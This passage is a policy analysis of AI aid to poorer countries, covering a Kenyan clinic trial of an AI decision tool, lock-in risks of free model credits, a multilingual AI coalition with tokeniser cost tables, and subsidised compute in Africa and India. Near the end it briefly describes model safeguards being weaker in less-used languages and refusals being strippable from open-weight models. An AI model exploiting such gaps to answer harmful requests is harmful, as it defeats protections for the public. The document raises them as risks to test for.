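Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and advised her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. The alert was useful because someone had measured and entered the heart rate, Njeri read the advice while the child was still there, and a specialist was available, but most clinics can't count on all three.

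Staff often ignore the AI's advice, even when it is good. In the Penda trial, the panel of family doctors rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20%, partly followed 57% and disregarded the rest. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, unlike the coaching period of the earlier study. In Kano, by contrast, following more of the advice might not have helped. About 53% of the model's recommendations would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's, compared with 58% of those that health workers chose to follow, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good ones. A programme therefore has to test its model's advice in its own clinics before pushing staff to follow it.

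The tool's advice can also arrive too late or go unseen. Some Penda clinicians were used to writing up visits after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda had to teach them to type during the consultation. When many clinics began using the tool at once, replies became so slow that clinicians had moved on before the advice arrived. In one early case, the model issued several red alerts recommending oxygen for an infant with low oxygen levels, and the child died. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the software did not yet display them reliably.

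A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee treatment either. Among adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure in the trial, 24% of those in the comparison group and 17% of those in the AI group started treatment. About one in twenty of the people whom clinicians classed as at risk of diabetes had a test. Delaying treatment can be sound, since doctors often want a second blood pressure reading before they prescribe, but some patients will have been unable to pay or come back. Several Penda clinicians asked for the tool to account for which drugs and treatments were available locally.

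Penda is also better run than most organisations. In 2019 and 2020 it introduced simple non-AI reminders and other improvements, and within a year the share of care that followed national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might achieve more in clinics that start from a lower standard. The advice itself may help more there, but such clinics are less likely to have steady power, managers who track alerts, or the electronic records that the model needs as input.

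Horizon 1000's $50 million budget at least leaves room for this, since it works out at $50,000 per clinic. A Penda clinic has about 25,000 visits a year, so at 4 cents a visit the model would cost it $1,000 a year. The programme could tackle the obstacles that these studies found if the partners spend most of the money on record systems, connections and coaching. But if a large part of the budget consists of credits for OpenAI's models, the programme will mostly supply the cheapest part of what clinics need.

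### Tied aid

Donor countries used to require poor countries to spend aid money on the donor's own goods. This practice, known as tied aid, raised project costs by an estimated 15% to 30%, and donors spent decades trying to end it. George (2026) argues in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* that free AI services could bring it back without any formal obligation to buy. If a ministry accepts free credits and builds its databases, routines and staff training around one company's product, leaving will be expensive by the time the credits run out.

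In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation pledged $200 million over four years for health, education and other areas. Anthropic's half consists of technical support and credits for its Claude models. Anthropic also signed a three-year agreement with Rwanda in February that gives government software developers free use of Claude. George points out that the public announcement leaves out what Rwanda will pay afterwards, how the company will handle data and what happens if the government wants to leave. Tech Policy Press had earlier asked who could renegotiate if Anthropic changed its prices or retired a model, since the agreement appears not to be binding.

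George's main example of aid with conditions is Kenya's five-year health agreement with the United States. It is worth about $2.5 billion, and the US would provide up to $1.6 billion of that. The agreement gives the US access to Kenyan health information systems and to aggregated data (totals and averages, not individual records). Opponents challenged it in court, partly over the data. On 9 October 2026, Kenya's Court of Appeal let the government go ahead for the time being, and a further hearing was due on 30 October. By August, 34 countries had signed US health agreements. Uganda's agreement gives American officials direct access to nine national data systems for seven years.

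US senators have asked in a letter whether American companies could use such data to train AI models. The State Department would not discuss the letter, but a spokesperson told reporters that under the agreements, neither the US government nor American firms receive data that could identify patients. This addresses privacy better than fairness, because anonymous data can still be valuable to a company, and the countries that supply it might want a share of the proceeds.

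The Kenyan dispute shows how much a donor can ask for when a health system depends on its money. It is weaker evidence about dependence on AI suppliers, because the donor is a government. A ministry could keep all its data in the country and still be unable to switch to another model.

Supporters of the partnerships have several replies. In Rwanda, Gates argued that health inequality will grow if Africa gets AI only after richer countries have benefited, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). Waiting for perfect terms does harm where, by George's figures, there is one health worker per 1,000 patients. A Gates Foundation director has said that governments' fear of being locked in shaped the partnership with Anthropic, and that the language data it produces will be free for anyone to use. iAfrica quotes Rachel Adams of the Global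 Center on AI Governance as saying that digital sovereignty cannot mean "total independence from global AI supply chains". But draft policies in Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya describe reliance on American technology companies as a threat.

Penda's experience suggests that the model may be the easiest part of AI Consult to replace. The tool uses a general-purpose model with written instructions, so Penda can substitute another company's model without rebuilding the tool. Penda spent months adjusting the instructions so that red alerts were neither too common nor too rare, and it might have to repeat some of that work for a new model. The bill would not be ruinous when free credits end, since a thousand clinics as busy as Penda's would spend about $1 million a year on the model at the trial's price. The record system is harder to replace because it belongs to a software company, EasyClinic, and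 contains the patients' histories and the code that triggers calls to the model.

### What an exit plan would contain

Reda Sadki, who runs a health training foundation in Geneva, offers a useful definition of independence for a health ministry. In Sadki (2026), in *You cannot download a data centre*, it consists of the ability to choose a supplier, to leave it and to judge its work. A contract that protected all three might include these terms:

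- The ministry can export every patient record in a standard format at any time, at no charge.
- The ministry owns the instructions, alert settings and test cases. The team behind the Penda trial has already published AI Consult's full instructions, so other health systems can adapt them.
- The contract fixes the price for some years after the free credits end, and requires long notice before the company raises it or retires a model.
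- A second company's model regularly takes the same tests, as does one that the ministry can download and run itself.
- Clinics keep a fallback for the day the service stops. Simple reminders like Penda's earlier ones would cover some common illnesses.
- The contract states who may see the data, who may train models on it and when the company must delete it, and the public can read these terms.

Most of these terms cost little if the ministry insists on them before the rollout. Testing a second model is the exception, because somebody has to pay for it every year. A donor serious about avoiding tied aid could cover that expense.

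Judging the supplier's work will probably be the hardest part. In the Penda trial, six experienced family doctors had to review 2,000 sets of notes and 1,000 alerts to evaluate one version of one tool. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so a ministry there could not count on the regulator to check the next version. The skill is also scarce outside medicine. In April 2026, South Africa withdrew a draft AI policy that warned against dependence on American technology companies, because AI tools that officials had used to help write it had invented some of the citations.

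## The 2026 partnership to make AI work in more languages

A health assistant can do harm if it misunderstands the patient. According to Pollard, the Gates Foundation has warned that a model with poor language data might report that a pregnant woman in Malawi has "thrown away water" when she means that her waters have broken. On 21 September 2026 the foundation announced a coalition to make AI work in more languages. Its 60 signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat also signed, as did Senegal's digital ministry, UNICEF and the World Bank. Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

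### What the members promised

The coalition aims to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*. Members intend to build open language data, create tests that measure progress and turn the data into tools, while protecting privacy and consent.

The commitment doesn't define "able to use", so a model that replies in Wolof but gets most answers wrong might count. The 3.4 billion figure also counts speakers of these languages rather than likely users. According to the ITU, about two billion people worldwide are offline, and many of them presumably speak these languages. The signatories acknowledge that connections, electricity and affordable devices need attention too, but they don't assign that work to anyone.

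The members have very few binding obligations. The joint text contains no sums of money, no targets for individual signatories and no penalty for missing the goal. A secretariat will track what each member commits to, and the Gates Foundation may encourage partners to fill the larger gaps. The coalition's structure and governance were not settled at the launch, and the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) gives members a year to develop them. By contrast, Gavi's vaccine manufacturers signed ten-year supply contracts with a fixed price ceiling.

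One signatory, the Coalition on Digital Impact, warns in its statement on joining that scale matters only if members follow through, and calls on developers to test their systems in languages with little data (CODI, 2026). Public test results may be the coalition's best means of pressure, since AI companies already compete over published scores.

### Why models handle some languages badly

Seven languages dominate online content, according to CODI. When a language has few web pages, a model has few examples of its grammar to learn from, and even fewer of how its speakers discuss a fever or a crop disease. Many languages are also spoken more than they are written. Speech models need recordings matched with transcripts, and most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have almost none. This shortage most affects people who find typing or reading difficult.

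Another disadvantage arises when software called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces, or tokens, before the model processes it. To build the tokeniser's vocabulary, developers typically start with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A program finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample, merges it into one token and repeats this until the vocabulary has perhaps 200,000 entries. Because English dominates the sample, a common English word usually becomes a single token, while a word in Odia, a language of eastern India, may stay split into many.

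Companies charge by the token and models write one token at a time, so languages whose text splits into more tokens are more expensive and slower to use. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context window. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that programming lessons needed 1.56 times as many GPT-4o tokens in Bengali as in English. For a student working in Bengali, a window of 128,000 tokens therefore holds only as much as about 82,000 tokens would in English.

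### What one greeting costs

OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) gives token counts in 20 languages for a short greeting in which the model introduces itself. The table shows four of these languages. The last two columns are calculated from GPT-4o's counts, at a price of $2.50 per million tokens read.

| Language | Tokens, older tokeniser | Tokens, GPT-4o | Ratio to English | Cost of reading it a million times |
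|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.00 | $60.00 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 1.29 | $77.50 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 1.38 | $82.50 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 1.88 | $112.50 |

The improvement is large. With the older tokeniser, the Telugu greeting took almost six times as many tokens as the English one.

But short everyday phrases make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports token counts for 2,009 professionally translated sentences. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Hindi needed 1.57 times as many tokens as English, Odia 5.01 times and Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script, 13.7 times. GPT-5 uses the same tokeniser. Willison (2026) describes an experiment suggesting that GPT-6 does too, although OpenAI has not confirmed it.

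Arimbur and colleagues work for a company that built a competing tokeniser, but they published their code and counts, so anyone can check their work. They estimate that a customer service bot handling 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o would cost about $600 in English and $3,000 in Odia. The Odia service would cost about $54 on the largest model from Sarvam, an Indian company whose tokeniser treats Indian languages far more evenly. Most of that saving comes from Sarvam's lower price per token. So a ministry could save more by choosing a cheaper model than by waiting for a fairer tokeniser, if the cheaper model's answers are good enough, which they did not test.

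African languages written in the Latin alphabet fare moderately well, and those with their own scripts do much worse. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that OpenAI's tokeniser uses 1.22 tokens per word in English, 1.87 in Swahili and 8.97 in Amharic, which has its own script and is widely spoken in Ethiopia. Somide infers that Amharic needs about 7.4 times as many tokens as English to express the same meaning. That is probably an overestimate, because Amharic words carry more meaning and a translation needs fewer of them. The same method gives an underestimate for languages that use more words than English.

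Developers can remove much of this disadvantage. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 needs 3.04 tokens per Amharic word, about a third as many as OpenAI's tokeniser. But a large vocabulary isn't enough by itself. Gemma 4 uses almost 11 tokens per word for N'Ko, a West African script, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 uses about 7.5 with a much smaller vocabulary, probably because that vocabulary includes more pieces of the script.

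Users can only choose between tokenisers, since changing one means changing the model. The coalition's joint text does not mention the problem. Anthropic and Google could start by publishing the tokenisers for Claude and Gemini, which outsiders cannot inspect, so that buyers could see in advance how each one splits text in their language.

### How large the quality gap is

A model may still give poor answers in a language that needs few tokens. Somide compared token counts with GPT-4o's results on AfroBench, a set of tests in African languages. The model answered multiple-choice knowledge questions, judged whether one sentence follows from another, and attempted school maths problems. The table shows six of the 15 languages.

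| Language | Tokens per word, relative to English | Knowledge | Following sentences | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 76.8% | 71.5% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 67.8% | 75.2% | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 56.8% | 71.8% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| Lingala | 1.48 | 60.8% | 32.7% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| Akan/Twi | 1.57 | 41.8% | 55.8% | 27.2% | 41.6% |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 34.8% | 52.7% | 23.6% | 37.0% |

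The same model solved three quarters of the maths problems in Swahili and fewer than a quarter in Wolof, although the two languages cost about the same to process. Across all 15 languages, Somide found no clear relationship between token cost and accuracy. Accuracy probably depends more on how much text in each language the model was trained on. Somide did not measure that, but it would explain why the model was more accurate in Amharic, by far the most expensive language in the table, than in three much cheaper ones.

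Lingala's 32.7% on the sentence test is about what a model would get by guessing among three answers. Since GPT-4o did far better in Lingala on the knowledge questions, the sentence test may be faulty. The comparison also has no English score, so it ranks African languages against each other without showing how far they all trail English.

This version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024. Newer models probably do better, but they have not closed the gap. When the coalition launched, Elizabeth Kelly, who runs Anthropic's programmes for social benefit, acknowledged that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". Somide's comparison cannot show how far the models of late 2026 lag. Regular public tests of each new model would show this, and the coalition has promised such tests.

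### Collecting speech, and who owns it

Google, one of the signatories, is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. India has nearly 800 districts, so an even split would be about 190 hours each. Local partners record people where they live, which captures dialects that a studio in the state capital would miss. People also have to transcribe at least some of the recordings.

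Some languages will never have that much data. Tech Policy Press suggests smaller models for groups of similar languages, and some of these models might also run on a phone.

The Mozilla Data Collective, another signatory, runs a platform where communities upload recordings and texts and decide how others may use them. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, told the Associated Press that AI's "original sin" was training on data taken from the internet. Lewis-Jong objects that people never agreed to this and that the internet represents most cultures poorly.

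The coalition promises both open licences and "data sovereignty", meaning that communities control their own data, but these promises can conflict. Under a fully open licence, anyone may use a collection of Wolof recordings, including a foreign company that sells a product built with them back to Wolof speakers. The community cannot withdraw the recordings later, because others will have copies. A licence that bars some uses or requires payment would preserve more control, but the data would no longer be open to everyone.

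Restrictions also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A large AI company can pay for a licence or hire its own speakers, while a start-up in Dakar may be able to do neither. If every community charges for its data, only the biggest developers might be able to afford to cover many languages. Free data help the start-up, but they help the large companies too. The signatories want communities to benefit in return through local ownership, training and research, but do not explain who would pay for this.

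Individual consent is not enough either. One speaker can agree to a recording but cannot agree for everyone else who speaks the language, and it is rarely obvious who could. A recorded voice can also identify the speaker, even if the project removes their name. If a speaker later changes their mind, the project may delete the recording, but a developer has no reliable way to remove what a model has already learned from it.

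### Current AI and the earlier funds

Several donors in the coalition were already paying for language work. The AI4D Funders Collaborative, which includes the Gates Foundation and development agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and Sweden, lists more than $100 million in commitments to AI in the Global South, with local languages as one of its topics. *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) reported a $10 million pledge from some of the same donors. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity* describes a programme covering more than 40 African languages and the announcement of Lingua Africa, a multi-million-pound project to build language data that communities govern. These sums may overlap, so adding them together would be misleading. The coalition mainly hopes to reach more people by coordinating such efforts better.

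Current AI has far more money. Governments, companies and foundations launched it in 2025 with an initial $400 million, and the MacArthur Foundation, one of its founders, says the target is $2.5 billion over five years. The fund supports locally relevant data, open standards and tools, and public oversight of AI. Language data fit the first purpose, but they compete for money with everything else the fund supports, and its work is not limited to poor countries.

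Current AI's founders did not set a number of people to reach, so its success will be harder to judge than the language coalition's. MacArthur's announcement is evidence of the $400 million that donors pledged, not of what the fund has spent, and it includes no spending schedule or share for languages. Current AI has since signed the language commitment. If it paid for recordings and tests, it would be the coalition's only member with a large budget and a stated duty to fund data.

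### Why the proliferation risk is small

Recordings of farmers and patients talking about daily life contain little that would help anyone attack a computer network or grow a pathogen. The coalition does not depend on more powerful AI. Mark Suzman, the head of the Gates Foundation, said that it would want to build these data sets for use with existing tools even if AI development stopped now. Like subsidised access, better language support mostly helps people use models that are already on sale. The most capable attackers can generally work in a major language anyway.

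One link to proliferation is that, according to researchers, model safeguards tend to be weaker in less-used languages. A model may therefore answer a harmful request that it would refuse in English. This is probably because developers train and test refusals, like other skills, mainly in widely used languages. Newer models seem to have narrowed the gap in large languages such as Hindi and Arabic, but there is too little public testing to tell whether they have done so in the smallest languages.

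This weakness existed before the coalition, but better language skills could make it matter more. A model with poor skills in a language answers both harmful and useful requests badly, and it answers both better as those skills improve. Developers therefore need to improve a model's refusals in a language along with its other skills. The coalition's section on safety covers privacy, consent and data sovereignty, but does not mention misuse. The coalition could fill that gap with little extra work by using its planned tests to check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in each new language. The detailed results would go only to the developer until it has fixed the problem.

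## Shared computing power and training in Africa and India

Turning speech recordings into a working model takes computing power, which few developers in poorer countries can afford. Most AI models train and run on chips called graphics processing units (GPUs), which cost about the same everywhere. *Bridging the new digital divide*, by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, puts the price of one GPU at 75% of annual output per head in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. In Kenya that would be around $1,500, the price of a good gaming card. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs well over ten times as much.

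Renting is the usual alternative. In 2024, the UN Development Programme's *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* estimated that just 5% of the people on Zindi, a network of African data scientists, had the computing power they needed. Most of that 5% rented it for about $1,000 a month, and everyone else relied on a laptop or a free Google service. UNDP estimated that $1,000 bought two hours a day on an ageing A100 chip, which is more than $16 an hour. Amazon rents out the newer H100 for about $3.90 an hour, according to *Equity-Free Accelerators for AI Startups* by GMI Cloud, a competitor, so either UNDP's figure was for a larger machine or prices have fallen sharply since.

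### Chips, electricity and networks

In 2023 the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, looked for AI computing capacity at six large cloud companies. *The geography of AI compute* reports that it found 187 cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, in only 39 economies, and that 101 of the regions were in OECD countries. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* reports that Europe and North America had 60% of the world's servers but 17% of its people.

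Companies have since announced a good deal of computing capacity in Africa. Cassava Technologies, working with Nvidia, plans to install 12,000 GPUs. The World Economic Forum describes the timelines of a project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 as "still evolving". A South African venture is installing 400 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and its partners name power density, cooling and delivery times as the bottlenecks. tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* describes obtaining the chips as the easier half of the job.

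Half of Africa's people lack reliable electricity, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* (2025). For a data centre, interruptions matter more than the price of power. A server with eight GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, and cooling might add another five. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs $2.25 an hour, while Amazon charges about $31 an hour for eight H100s. A power cut leaves this expensive equipment idle, and a training run loses any unsaved work.

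Distance from the data centre matters little for text chat. A written answer is only a few kilobytes, and sending it from Europe to Africa adds a fraction of a second, which people notice mainly in spoken conversation. United Nations University's *Africa’s artificial intelligence future needs local roots* makes a better argument for local data centres than speed. They can keep working when an undersea cable breaks, although they don't help users who have no signal.

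### UNDP's African programmes

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development opened in Rome in June 2025. Italy's industry ministry and UNDP run it with the G7's endorsement. Cineca, an Italian research consortium, provides time on its Leonardo supercomputer, and Microsoft and Amazon provide cloud credits.

Startups and research teams from 14 African countries could apply for the Hub's six-month computing programme, according to Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme opens for African AI innovators*. The Hub chose 120 from more than 300 applicants, according to The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution*. Most places were for young companies not yet ready to use much computing power. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) reports that the Hub announced 1.5 million GPU hours for 130 innovators in February 2026. The hours are grants,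 so the startups do not pay for them. The cloud credits are worth another $3 million, according to the Embassy of Italy in Nairobi's *From Turin, the AI Hub Ignites Africa-Europe AI Collaboration and Matchmaking* (2026).

Each innovator gets about 11,500 hours on average, equivalent to running eight chips for two months. That is enough to adapt an existing model to a new language, but far too little to train a large one. The 1.5 million hours would cost about $4 million on the open market, at $2.50 to $3 an hour. With the credits, the whole package is worth roughly $7 million.

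It is unclear how many of the 1.5 million hours the startups have used. More than 50 were running live services by March, and all 130 had used Leonardo by June, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026). The Italian embassy's June figures list the hours as "deployed", but the partners do not appear to have published how many were used.

Some of the products are further along. Chestify AI Labs has screened nearly 50,000 patients with software that reads chest X-rays, and Crane AI Labs has run a model for Luganda, a Ugandan language, on Leonardo. DeepLeaf, which monitors crops, serves about five million farmers, according to its founder. These numbers measure only how many people the products reach, and the clinic trials in Nairobi suggest that patients may gain little from a tool even when many clinicians use it.

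Through its timbuktoo programme, UNDP is also setting up small computing centres in Kenya, Rwanda, Malawi, South Africa, Togo and Zambia. They will run on renewable energy when it is available, and UNDP expects them to save up to $600,000 a year. In October 2026 UNDP signed an agreement with GSMA to improve access to computing power for pilot projects through timbuktoo and to connect African developers with companies that could use their work. Judging by Tanner's *GSMA partners with UNDP to boost Africa’s AI ecosystem*, the agreement covers aims and cooperation and seems to have no budget of its own. Mobile operators could still be useful partners, because they already have billing systems and customers in places that AI companies barely reach.

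A much larger plan is at an early stage. UNDP and the African Development Bank hope to direct $1 billion a year into African AI for ten years, starting in five countries and reaching twenty by the end of 2027. The money would come from governments, development banks and private investors, whom the partners are still inviting to join. At the February launch, the partners said the plan could create up to 45 million jobs by 2035. By October, the estimate in UNDP (2026) was 25 million.

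### India's subsidised chips

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.15 billion at ₹90 to the dollar. Private cloud companies bid to supply AI chips at a fixed hourly price, and the government pays part of the bill for users it approves rather than buying the chips itself. Startups, small firms, researchers, students and public agencies can apply.

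By March 2026 the companies had offered 38,231 GPUs, compared with an original target of 10,000. Of the 190 projects approved by then, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to startups and small firms, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

Ministers usually quote a price of ₹65 per GPU hour. The government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025), that the average winning bid was ₹115 and that it would cover up to 40%, so users would pay at least ₹69. The most powerful chips cost more. In the table, the full prices for eight-chip servers come from IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026), and the other figures are calculated.

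| Chip | Full price per chip-hour | After 40% subsidy | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40S | ₹68 | ₹41 | $0.45 |
| Nvidia H200 | ₹141 | ₹84 | $0.94 |
| Nvidia H100 | ₹153 | ₹92 | $1.02 |
| Nvidia B200 | ₹323 | ₹194 | $2.15 |

Even without the subsidy, an H100 is cheap by world standards, at $1.70 an hour. But four H200s cost ₹1,020 an hour while eight cost only ₹1,125, so a team that rents four pays almost twice as much per chip.

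Many of the chips are idle. The Economic Times, citing a letter from IndiaAI to the cloud companies, reported that the companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users and 7,418 (22%) were in use. The personal site veda.ng, which compares such reports with parliamentary replies, found that IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore, or 4% of its budget, by February 2026. This fits the low usage, since the government pays for chips only when someone uses them, and isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

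By August the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The full pool could deliver that many hours in ten days. The approved total probably excludes the companies India chose to build its own large models. Sarvam, the best known of them, reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU hours. The government subsidized ₹99 crore of the cost and may convert the subsidy into a 1–2% stake in the company, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* (2026).

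Yet Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported in October that Indian startups complain they can't get chips. *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) gives several explanations from interviews with people in the industry. A lease lasts at most seven days, which is risky for a team adapting a model and of little use to one that has promised customers a service for a year. Many of the chips suit running models better than training them. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, suspects that first-come, first-served allocation would favour institutions that are good at writing proposals. The cloud companies will probably offer their capacity to foreign customers, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

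The risk of misuse depends on how much computing power one user gets. A startup with an average AI Hub allocation could remove the refusals from an open-weight model, but this would take only a small part of the allocation, and anyone can buy the full amount of computing time for about $30,000. Sarvam's reported allocation was about 1,500 times larger, enough to train a substantial model from scratch. At that scale, a government has good reason to test the model for dangerous capabilities before the company releases it. According to veda.ng, India's plan allots about 0.2% of the budget to safe and trusted AI.

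### What it costs to serve a million users

A government that wants to offer its citizens an AI assistant can build a data centre or rent computing power from a foreign cloud. The figures in the following example are invented but plausible, except for the prices and server capacity published by IndiaAI and GMI.

- Each of a million users asks three questions a day, and each answer takes 20 seconds to produce. On average the system is working on 694 answers at once, and at the busiest time on three times as many, about 2,080.
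- One eight-chip server handles 75 answers at once. IndiaAI suggests 70 to 80 concurrent users for an H200 server running Mixtral 8x7B, an older French open-weight model. The service therefore needs 28 servers, plus two spares.
- A server costs $300,000 and lasts four years. The building, cooling and network equipment cost $3 million and last ten.
- Each server draws 15 kilowatts including cooling, and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Staff, repairs and the internet connection cost $600,000 a year.
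- The foreign cloud charges $3.90 per chip-hour for H100s, which handle as many users as H200s.

The local data centre then costs $2.25 million a year for servers, $0.3 million for the building and equipment, $0.59 million for electricity and $0.6 million for everything else.

| Option | Servers paid for, on average | Cost per server-hour | Cost per year | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centre | 30 | $14.20 | $3.7m | $3.74 |
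| IndiaAI at full price | 30 | $12.50 | $3.3m | $3.29 |
| IndiaAI with 40% subsidy | 30 | $7.50 | $2.0m | $1.97 |
| Foreign cloud, rented all day | 30 | $31.20 | $8.2m | $8.20 |
| Foreign cloud, rented as needed | 12 | $31.20 | $3.3m | $3.28 |

The foreign cloud charges more than twice as much per hour, but the government can give back most of the servers at night. If that works smoothly, renting is slightly cheaper than owning. A cloud that charges $2.50 per chip-hour would lower the cost of renting to $2.1 million.

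Owned servers in this example would be busy less than a third of the time, so the owner would need others to use them the rest of the time, such as researchers who can train models overnight. Building would also add $0.9 million a year in interest, at 15% on an average debt of $6 million, which is more than a doubling of the electricity price would add. A small country would do even worse by building, because it would need almost as many engineers to run five servers as to run thirty.

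### What the training agreements promise

Both programmes include training. UNDP brought young developers from five of its six timbuktoo countries to Johannesburg in December 2026 for a five-day workshop on building AI (Whitehead, 2026, *UNDP Brings Young AI Innovators From Five Countries to Johannesburg*). India has budgeted ₹883 crore for skills and aims to enrol more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students. It has identified sites for 543 training laboratories, and 27 were open by early 2026.

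AI companies also offer training directly to governments, usually on looser terms. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI and Chile's science ministry signed a memorandum called OpenAI for Chile. The two sides will look at using AI in the ministry's paperwork and will train civil servants to use it safely. Startups may get technical advice and mentoring. The memorandum is not binding and, in OpenAI's words, sets "no investment or purchasing commitment". A joint team will decide later what each side provides (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*).

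So far, Chile and OpenAI have promised each other little more than attention. Chile could still come to depend on one supplier, as could health ministries that accept free credits, but Chile already has its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries.

Google DeepMind has partnerships on science, education, public services and security with Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and institutions in India. Some have produced definite results, such as a prototype meant to halve the time British planners take to decide applications. Google DeepMind's *Working with governments worldwide to benefit people through frontier AI* lists principles and projects but includes almost nothing about what either side must do. India is the only one of the partner countries that is not rich. Companies have an obvious reason to begin with governments that can pay, and a partnership for underserved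 societies would need to fund trainers itself or make training a condition of buying the model.

### What should a poorer country buy?

The World Bank backs "small AI", which its chief knowledge officer, Paschal Donohoe, describes as models compact enough to run on a phone with a weak signal. He gives the example of soil advice for Indian farmers, since there will never be enough agricultural scientists to visit every small farm. He thinks such tools could bring growth within decades that might otherwise have taken centuries (Stan, 2026, *World Bank backs 'small AI' for developing countries*). Soil advice seems unlikely to achieve that much. The head of the IMF, Kristalina Georgieva, added that governments must first supply electricity and digital infrastructure, which many still don't. Almost a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity.

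Phones are also limited by their memory. A model with two billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs a gigabyte on top of what the phone's other software uses. GSMA is piloting $40 smartphones in six African countries, but its *Pioneering affordable access in Africa* (2026) warns that rising memory prices threaten both cheap phones and AI that runs on them. The poorest users may have to rely on AI run on servers for some years.

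Grigorian (2026), of the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that debt leaves many governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy, and that they often measure its full cost badly. Grigorian thinks they would do better to improve governance and help businesses use existing AI. Sahdev (2026) makes a similar criticism of India’s AI mission in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*. Computing takes more than 40% of the mission’s budget, although Sahdev argues that it is the only input that gets cheaper every year without public money. The mission’s data platform gets about 2%, even though data in Indian languages does not get cheaper in the same way.

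UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* argues for owning computing power because countries without it will "continually pay rent" to those that have it. It compares this to the pandemic, when the lack of vaccine factories hurt Africa. The comparison is fair for supply cutoffs. But a vaccine factory that works well in 2026 will still be useful in 2036, while AI chips need replacing about every four years, with imports that require a foreign government's permission.

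Sadki expects that most developing countries will never control their own hardware, but says a ministry can still keep a copy of a model and run it wherever computing power is available.

These positions suit different needs, so they conflict less than their supporters suggest. A soil-advice tool for farmers may run on a phone. A tax office that handles confidential records and a university that trains models all year both have reason to want servers in the country. The Indian figures are a reason not to buy chips before finding users, because at 22% use, each useful hour on a chip costs its owner more than four times as much as it would at full use. Countries could begin by renting, then build once they have enough steady work to fill the machines, ideally sharing them with their neighbours.

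### How American rules limit the choice

Nvidia and its main American competitors design nearly all the chips in these programmes, so the US government can limit who gets them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most of the rest, including India and nearly all African countries, each faced a limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for companies that passed a security review.

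Few African countries would have come near the limit. India might have, since its shared pool alone has 38,231 GPUs, though some are too weak to have counted toward the limit. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, arguing that it burdened American firms and offended the countries in the middle tier.

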